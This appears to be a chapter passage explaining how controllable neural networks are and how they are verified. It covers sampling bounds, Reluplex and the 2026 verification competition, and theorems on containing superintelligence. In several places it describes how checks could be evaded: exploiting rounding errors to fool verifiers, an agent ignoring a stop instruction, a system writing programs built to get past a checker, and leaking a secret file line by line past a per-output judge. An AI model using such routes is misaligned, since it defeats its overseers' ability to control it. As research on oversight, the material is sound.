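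### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound does not cover outputs rarer than p. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing among 528 samples. An output with a probability of 1 in 200 has a 93% chance of appearing, so the estimate may include it even though users could rarely get it.

With greedy decoding, each input has only one reply, so p is the share of inputs that lead to a given output. A deliberate search may find prompts so unusual that random sampling would never produce them, such as the short nonsense prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found.

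The guarantee also holds only for the chosen prompt distribution, starting states and measurement, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In a footnote, they say they checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels of formality, including the extremes of 0 and 1. When they report that a level is uncontrollable, they therefore mean that the tested style of request did not reliably produce it.

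Sampling is therefore better suited to testing whether users can get what they want than whether something harmful can never happen. To apply it to harm, Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins, safe and unsafe. At p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 368 samples, but covering an output with a probability of one in a million would take 3.7 million. As with the forecasts of rare behaviour, the result also would not apply to attackers who choose their prompts differently.

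### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, were prompted to write a story with a given formality, such as 25.65%. A separate network scored each reply. If the score was off, the next message contained the requested and actual scores and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns. The starting states were conversation openings written by another model, and p was 0.05.

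When the first request contained no examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. When the request contained five examples, ranging from 0% to 100% formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. One turn with examples widened the controllable set more than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but less for SmolLM3-3B.

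The transcripts help explain the gain from examples. When asked for 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which closely follows the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired." The scorer rated this reply at 12.27%. After one correction, the model wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. In other dialogues, feedback led the model to overshoot the target.

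The results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows how much of the requested range each model's estimated controllable set covered after five turns, with examples in the prompt.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Not all | All | All |
| An even or odd number, as requested | Not all | All | Not all |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

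Qwen3-4B was the best model on formality and the worst on word length, where it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it failed after too many of the openings to be fully controllable. A high average score can therefore hide starting states from which a request doesn't work.

Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on formality, without giving them examples. Larger versions covered more of the scale, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest ones and then levelled off. At 14 billion weights, the average error was still about 0.25, compared with about 0.33 for picking scores at random.

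The team asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, using 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with a detection program. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Random counts would be off by about 7 on average, so the request did influence the number of objects, but someone who asked for ten apples could easily get six or fourteen. The detector may also have miscounted some pictures.

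In another test, each request specified a colour saturation for the image. FLUX-s and a second model, SDXL, produced the whole range of saturations, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The models pass the formal test of controllability because every saturation was reachable, but they give the user almost no practical control over which one appears.

### From small models to frontier models

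These figures may not carry over to the strongest current models, which are far larger and have had much more training. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest version of Qwen tested here. Since the controllable set grew with model size, a frontier model might cover the whole formality scale without any examples. An agent could also count letters by running a short program and correct its sentence before replying.

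But the trend across small models is weak evidence about any particular frontier model. On word length, performance jumped at 4 billion weights, and on formality, calibration levelled off. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, which should shrink the reachable set. If a larger model can produce a wider range of outputs, some of the additional ones may be harmful, so progress on the first demand can work against the second.

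The method needs only a model's replies, so outsiders could apply it to a frontier model whose weights are secret. The number of dialogues would then be the main obstacle, especially for agents that may take hundreds of steps to finish a task.

### When people are in control

The formal definitions describe what inputs can do to a system, but not who supplies the inputs, what those people are trying to achieve, or whether they understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it.

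In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

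Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people's goals instead of the machine. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Much of the debate is about controlling AI systems, but they point out that controlling a thing may not be enough to get what one wants. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

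On this account, people need to be able to set and change goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the different parts of an organisation or system must also fit together well enough. People can lose control if any of these fails, even if no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Each program may have done exactly what its user asked, but the courts can no longer do their work.

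Formal controllability is not sufficient for control in either sense. A weapon that fires whenever someone presses a button responds perfectly to its operator's input, but it fails the tracking condition if it fires even when the target turns out to be a hospital. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody who built or used it understood what it could do. The saturation test does not give control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because a user who wants a particular result has no reliable way to get it.

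In the Uber accident described earlier, the loop failed at its last step, because the software detected the pedestrian and determined that the car had to brake, but could not intervene. The safety driver could presumably have braked, so some input would have stopped the car, but nobody supplied it in time.

The network doesn't need to be controllable either. Nobody can instruct a smoke detector to stay silent during a fire, and its owner is better off for that. Similarly, users may have no way to steer the answers of a network that flags tumours in scans. It could still satisfy tracking by responding to the right facts, and tracing if a doctor who understands its weaknesses supervises it and takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

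The larger arrangement of people, software and permissions around the network must have something close to controllability. By Chin and colleagues' definition, its members are in control only if they can bring about the outcomes they aim for from the situations they are likely to meet. They may be able to do this without the network's cooperation. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, its operator can still stop it by cutting off its access, provided the operator notices in time and the cut-off works.

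Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody. Version A of the booking assistant lets a malicious guest delete the guest list, so the hotel loses control of its own records. Version C offers guests fewer options and gives the hotel more control.

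## Proving that a network stays within a limit

Unlike sampling, verification can prove that a trained network with fixed weights meets a specification, such as "the output never exceeds 1.5", on every input in a stated set. Such a proof establishes a behavioural limit. Verification may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the specification, or the program may run out of time before it finds either.

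### Inputs that ordinary tests miss

The altered pictures of cars described earlier are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for changes that would cause a failure, rather than changing pixels at random. Many of the altered pictures also caused errors in networks with different architectures or training data.

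A single neuron illustrates why ordinary tests miss small input changes that have a large effect. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight of the neuron is either 0.1 or −0.1, and someone changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total typically moves by about 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.1/255, or about 1.2. Adding random noise will almost never produce that combination, but a deliberate search can find it easily.

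Nobody can try all the possibilities either. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can stay the same or move one step up or down, the picture has about 10^1,466 versions. A proof has to cover them all without running the network on each one.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

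y = h1 − h2

The specification is that y never falls below 0.

The simplest method is to pass a lowest and a highest value through each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are safe, because the true range always lies inside them. But they are too loose to prove the specification, because they ignore the connection between the two neurons. A value of −1 would require h1 to be 0 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 as well.

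A better method, called relaxation, replaces ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it. For a number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 simply equals it. Therefore

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This would be enough to prove that y never falls below −0.6, but not that it never falls below 0.

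We can get the exact answer by splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h2 = 0, and y = x1 + x2. In both cases y lies between 0 and 2, so the specification holds for every input. If the specification were instead that y never exceeds 1.5, the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 would be a counterexample, because they give y = 2.

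Branch-and-bound programs first compute a bound by relaxation. If that doesn't prove the specification and a search finds no counterexample, they pick a neuron, split the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off, and start again on each. A network of ReLU neurons has only finitely many cases, so the program must finish eventually, unlike programs for the undecidable questions mentioned earlier. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, up to about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

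### Aircraft that avoid each other

The first well-known success on a realistic system was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), from Stanford. It checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together took less than 3 megabytes.

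Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

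Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, for its values before and after ReLU. As the program searches for a counterexample, it allows pairs of values that don't fit the ReLU function and repairs them one by one. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only after repairing that neuron five times. Often only about 10% of the neurons needed this split, which is why the program could finish.

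Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on many:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a counterexample | Networks unsettled when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
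| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 (42 each) | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 4 (1 each) | 0 | 0 |
| 7. At a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. At a large vertical separation and after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

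The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault in the network. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 came from a fault in the specification. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the developers decided that this was acceptable.

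Katz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For one of these inputs, they found another within a distance of 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and they proved that there was none within 0.025. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because this requires comparing two copies of the network.

### Why the problem is hard

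Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP. They did so by turning logical formulas into networks. Suppose a formula requires "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c, and the whole clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, ReLU gives 0, and the result is 1. If all three are false, the result is 0. A formula with n clauses becomes a network that adds up n such results. Whether the network can ever output n is then the same question as whether the formula can be true. (Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so the full proof adds neurons that force each input close to 0 or 1.)

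An algorithm that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. But this result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks were.

### The record in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen programs and 3,373 scored problems in the main track. Each problem combined a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

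The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple program that used relaxation and a search for counterexamples, but no splitting, settled 46%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the groups.

| Networks | Number of weights | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
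| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |

Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. In 2017, property 1 alone took Reluplex more than four days of computing. The competition's main track has also grown. It had 16 groups of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 24 in 2026. But the problems change from year to year, and organisers often leave out the easy ones, so the success rates don't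 measure progress or the share of everyday cases that a program could settle.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the competition's winning program settled every problem on it. Some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. The transformers are harder partly because attention multiplies vectors and applies softmax. These operations produce curves, so a program can't split them into two straight pieces as it can with ReLU. The transformers in the competition were heavily simplified, with only two or three layers and a replacement for the usual normalisation, and they classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

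The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The group that designed these problems had removed most pictures with known adversarial examples, and it warns that the problems may not reveal faulty proofs. A program that always answered "proved" might score well on them. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

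Researchers are also adapting these methods to language models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, works towards verifying large GPT models, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about what happens inside a network from one input to a bounded neighbourhood of inputs. The gap in scale is still very large. DeepSeek-V4 has more than 10,000 times as many weights as VGG-16, and its users want it to handle text of every kind rather than just small changes to one picture.

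The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot's work. One recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot, and the other identifies medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector. For each sentence, the designers drew a box around the vectors of several rewordings, and a proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the vectors, or a rewording whose vector falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence would produce.

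Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier. One group of problems used networks trained this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first network in the table below was trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each number, and the second, changes of up to 8/255.

| Allowed change | Correct on unaltered test images | Proved correct under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
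| 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 57% | 35% |

Stronger guarantees therefore came with lower accuracy. For the smaller change, α,β-CROWN timed out on 7% of the images, so the true share of robust images may be somewhat higher.

### Guarantees over time

A proof about a single output isn't enough for a controller that acts repeatedly, because each action changes the next input. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combines proofs about the network with equations for the system it controls.

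They demonstrate the method on a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The car has a position p and a velocity v, and at each step the network chooses an action u, which is −1 (push left), 0 or 1 (push right). The new position is p + v, and the new velocity is

v + 0.0015(u + d) − 0.0025cos(3p)

where d is a random disturbance. The engine contributes at most 0.0015 and gravity up to 0.0025, so the car can't drive straight up. It has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

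The method divides all combinations of position and velocity into small cells. For each cell, a verification program works out which actions the network could choose anywhere inside it. The equations then give a region that contains every possible next state. For example, if the position is between −0.50 and −0.49 and the velocity is between 0.010 and 0.011, the next position must be between −0.490 and −0.479. Every cell that overlaps the region counts as reachable, and the calculation is repeated from those cells. The result contains every state the system can reach, along with some it can't, so any state outside the result is impossible.

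Julian and Kochenderfer started from every possible state, represented by 341,523 cells. With no disturbance, the reachable set eventually shrank to only states at the goal, which proved that the car always gets there. The proof still held with disturbances of up to 0.25, a quarter as strong as a full push.

They also tried replacing the verification program with 34 million ordinary tests, at 100 random points in each cell. The tests missed one possible action in one cell. ReluVal, a program that tracks bounds as formulas, found every action in less than half the time the random tests took. Reluplex took about 16 hours and at first reported three extra actions from just outside the cell boundaries, which a stricter tolerance removed.

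The number of cells limits the method. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. Julian and Kochenderfer also applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance, but applying it to a language model agent would be much harder. The agent's state includes thousands of tokens and whatever its tools can change, and nobody has equations for how a user will reply.

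### Limits built into the output layer

Designers can avoid the search for a proof by making some outputs impossible from the start. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, most of them at the carmaker Porsche, describe a design called ConstraintNet, which adds a fixed final layer with no adjustable weights. The earlier layers produce one score for each corner of a permitted region. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and the output is the average of the corners in those proportions:

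output = Σ share × corner

An average of this kind always lies inside the region.

The designers of the heater in an earlier section meant it never to run above 1 kilowatt, but its neuron could output 1.5. With this final layer, the corners would be 0 and 1 kilowatt. If the scores are 1 for the lower corner and 3 for the upper one, the shares are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 0.88 kilowatts. No scores can push the output above 1 kilowatt, so the intended limit is now part of the architecture and survives retraining.

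The permitted region can change with every input. In one example, a network locates the nose and eyes in a photograph, and the region keeps all three within a box around the face, with the eyes above the nose. In another, limits on the output help a car follow the vehicle ahead without hitting it. Because the output changes smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can train the network with the layer in place.

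The guarantee is only useful if the network is given the right region, which Brosowsky and colleagues allow to come from a person, a set of rules or a second neural network. If a face detector mistakenly draws its box around a lamp, the network is guaranteed to place the nose inside that box. The formula also works only for convex regions. The safe positions for a car approaching a tree don't form a convex region, because they lie to the left and right of the tree, and the average of a safe point on each side can be the tree itself. No known method describes harmless text as a region with corners.

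### What a proof leaves open

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on computers that round numbers. In the small network above, y is greater than 0 whenever x2 is greater than 0, since y is either 2x2 or x1 + x2. But suppose x1 is 1 and x2 is one billionth. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers rounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to 1, so it outputs y = 0, and the proven property is false on that computer.

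In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that people can exploit rounding errors. By searching where rounding changed the result, they found adversarial examples for image classifiers and pictures for which a verification program had ruled out such examples. They also built networks that made another type of verification program reach wrong conclusions.

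Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex's results were not fully guaranteed, because the program used rounded arithmetic. Some newer programs allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is designed to remain correct despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding still affects how the competition's organisers judge counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one on a fixed version of standard software, and accepted it as proof of a violation only if it broke the specification with no margin for error. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could come out differently on another system. Rounding can also vary with the batch size, which can change the order in which numbers are added, so a proof for a deployed network has to allow for every order that the server might use.

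Verification programs can also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the thirteen competing programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong; the winner gave only one. Most of the wrong answers came from Agate, an early version with a fault in how it reported counterexamples. The organisers hope to eventually require each program to output a proof that a separate program can check, much as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

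Even a flawless proof covers only its specification. A proof that no small change alters a classifier's answer doesn't show that the answer was right. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that it will keep making that mistake under every small change. The proof also doesn't cover a sticker on the sign unless the specified inputs include stickers. For ACAS Xu, people could at least state what they wanted in terms of distances, angles and scores, and they still got property 2 wrong. Nobody has an agreed way to write "does no harm" as a condition on a language model's output, partly because the same paragraph about a poison could help a doctor or a murderer.

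### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think these methods can nevertheless be extended to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Christian Szegedy, Clark Barrett (who worked on Reluplex) and others, proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of an accident per year.

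In the small example of the car in the valley, the world model is the pair of equations for position and velocity, the specification is that the car reaches the goal, and the verifier is the reachability calculation. The calculation also allows for disturbances, which shows how a proof can tolerate errors in the world model if their maximum size is known.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the situations that worry people most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. He thinks living things and societies are too complex to model, and too hard to measure, for anyone to prove strong guarantees about them. For example, a proof that a new molecule is harmless would need an accurate model of the human body. Defenders can answer that a cautious model may be enough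 for a narrower task. To show that an agent won't leak a file, we only need to show that no permitted action sends it anywhere; we don't need to predict what people would do with it. That shifts much of the work to the access limits around the agent, which conventional software enforces and people have more experience verifying.

Dalrymple's own plan also started with narrower tasks. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that he directed. It aimed to have advanced AI help people build the world model and the proof for a system with a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

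Progress since then has been fastest on the verifier. AI systems can now write verification software as well as the Lean proofs described earlier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, by using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, for two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no wrong answers. Easier proofs would make the approach more practical wherever people already have a good world model and a clear specification, as they do for aircraft and power grids. They would help much less with a general-purpose assistant, because no developer has published a world model or a specification of that kind for one.

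## Whether impossibility theorems rule out control

Some researchers argue that completely solving the problem of controlling advanced AI is mathematically impossible, however much verification improves. Most of their arguments start from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem and the perfect harm-checker

The halting problem is to decide, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number would run forever if it had unlimited memory. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem correctly for every program and every input.

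Suppose someone had written such an algorithm, called Halts. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it would run forever. If we give Contrary its own code, it does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

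A perfect harm-checker would run into the same problem. Suppose an algorithm called Harm could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would hurt anyone. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, we would write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P on x in a simulation with no connection to the outside world.
2. Cut the power to a hospital.

The second step happens only if the first one finishes, so the new program is harmful exactly when P stops on x. We could therefore use Harm to determine whether P stops on x, without running the new program. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

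Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

### What the authors claim is impossible

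Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the harm-checker argument to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person. Their argument has five premises:

1. Containing a program means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise.
2. This requires deciding beforehand whether the program would do harm.
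3. A superintelligence can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.
4. At least one harmful action is available to it.
5. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether a run would do harm.

They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which rules out control that is perfect, automatic and decided in advance. They accept that approximate methods might work with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. A 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible, while the published version says this of "total containment". The Max Planck Society's press release dropped that qualification from its headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, although its text describes a limit on any single algorithm.

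The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can make such a system safer but never completely safe. He grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations.

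Yampolskiy dismisses partial control because, where human extinction is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a judgement about risk that no theorem supports. A safeguard that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 0.1% would be extremely valuable. Yampolskiy also focuses on the worst case. If people could control the hardest system, they could control easier ones, but failing with the hardest would not show that they must fail with the rest. He expects technology to eventually force people to face the hardest case, which may be right but is a forecast.

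In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claimed to prove, also using the halting problem, that people cannot fully control sufficiently general agents. They still think a "soft" form of control is possible, in which agents with different aims keep one another in check.

### Every program or one program

The most common objection is that people don't need to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. Similarly, Katz and colleagues proved properties of particular aircraft networks without being able to judge all programs.

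Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. If a machine runs whatever program it receives, predicting what it will do is as hard as predicting what every program will do. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that useful tasks don't require it. This reply has weakened since 2021, because programming agents now write and run new programs as part of their ordinary work.

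For these agents, the premise that a harmful action is available is easier to challenge. A program inside a working sandbox with no network connection can't send a file to anyone, whatever it computes.

Control doesn't require a forecast either, as with the thermostat described earlier. A timer can stop a program after an hour, even if nobody can tell whether the program would have stopped by itself. Software that checks each command before carrying it out can block a deletion that nobody foresaw. Such checks work only if the software can recognise from the command that it would cause harm, which is easier for a file deletion than for bad medical advice.

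A checker may also refuse programs it can't verify as harmless. Suppose it rejects every program that contains a "delete" command. It will reject "if 1 + 1 = 3, delete the guest list", which is harmless because the deletion never runs. But it will never let a deletion through, provided the language has no other way to delete things. The theorems show that a checker that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong, but designers can make all its mistakes false alarms. The positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues mention therefore need not mean that some harmful programs get through. The drawback is that the checker also rejects some useful programs, and a checker that rejected every program would prevent all harm but leave nothing to run.

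### Programs that are hard to judge

Some individual programs are also hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for centuries.

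Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether to let programs run. The gatekeeper follows rules, and every verdict under them comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether a single method could eventually confirm every violation of a rule, or every case of compliance with it.

| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by watching the program run | No |
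| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but checking some programs takes about T steps |

Watching can't confirm that the secret is safe, because two runs whose outputs have matched so far may differ later. If one run stops producing output, an observer can't tell whether it has finished or is just slow. Watching also can't prove that the rule about answering has been broken, because an answer could still come after any wait, however long.

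The last row shows that questions with a time limit are answerable but can still be hard. If a checker always finished well before the limit, a program could run the checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result for AI systems that never give a wrong answer. For any time limit, there is a program that such a system cannot judge without running for almost the whole limit, although a person can give a short proof of the right answer.

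Programs like these take deliberate effort to construct. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some designed to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs may be a poor guide to what an AI system would write, and a system could write the difficult kind to get past a checker. But a gatekeeper who rejects any program without a proof would reject those too.

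### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with three bits of memory can be in only eight states. If it receives no new input, makes no random choices and is still running after eight steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same loop forever. Watching it for eight steps is therefore enough to tell whether it will ever stop. The same method works for a computer with M bits of memory, but it can take 2^M steps, which is about 10^301,030 for a million bits.

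One pass through a trained network always stops, and a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 positions allow about 10^4,699 inputs. Verification programs don't test inputs one by one, although their task is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks.

Small changes in these assumptions can determine whether an algorithm exists. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a model give a certain output, for a type of language model that reads text in order and carries a summary forward. No algorithm can solve this problem for every such model if the precision is unlimited, or even if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the context length is limited, the problem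 becomes NP-complete and therefore solvable in principle.

Limits on running time help in the same way. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that an algorithm can check agents with memory over a bounded number of steps. For agents with tools, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that safety is decidable only under several constraints, and removing any one of them makes it undecidable.

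### Building machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building such constraints into the design. They accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI system. But developers can combine a finite number of components that always finish, such as additions, multiplications and activation functions, into a system that also always finishes. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L inputs to check.

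Since checking them all is usually impractical, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" function examines each output as the system runs, and if it rejects one, the software sends a fixed, approved output instead. For the hotel's booking assistant, the judge could reject any deletion of the guest list, and the software would send a polite refusal. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network computes. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical problem is writing the judge.

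They also point out that putting the model in a loop, as developers do with agents, can undo the guarantee, because the judge approves one output at a time and the loop may never end. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This solves the halting problem for that system, but an agent could still do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as sending out a secret file one line at a time. To catch this, the judge would have to examine the whole sequence.

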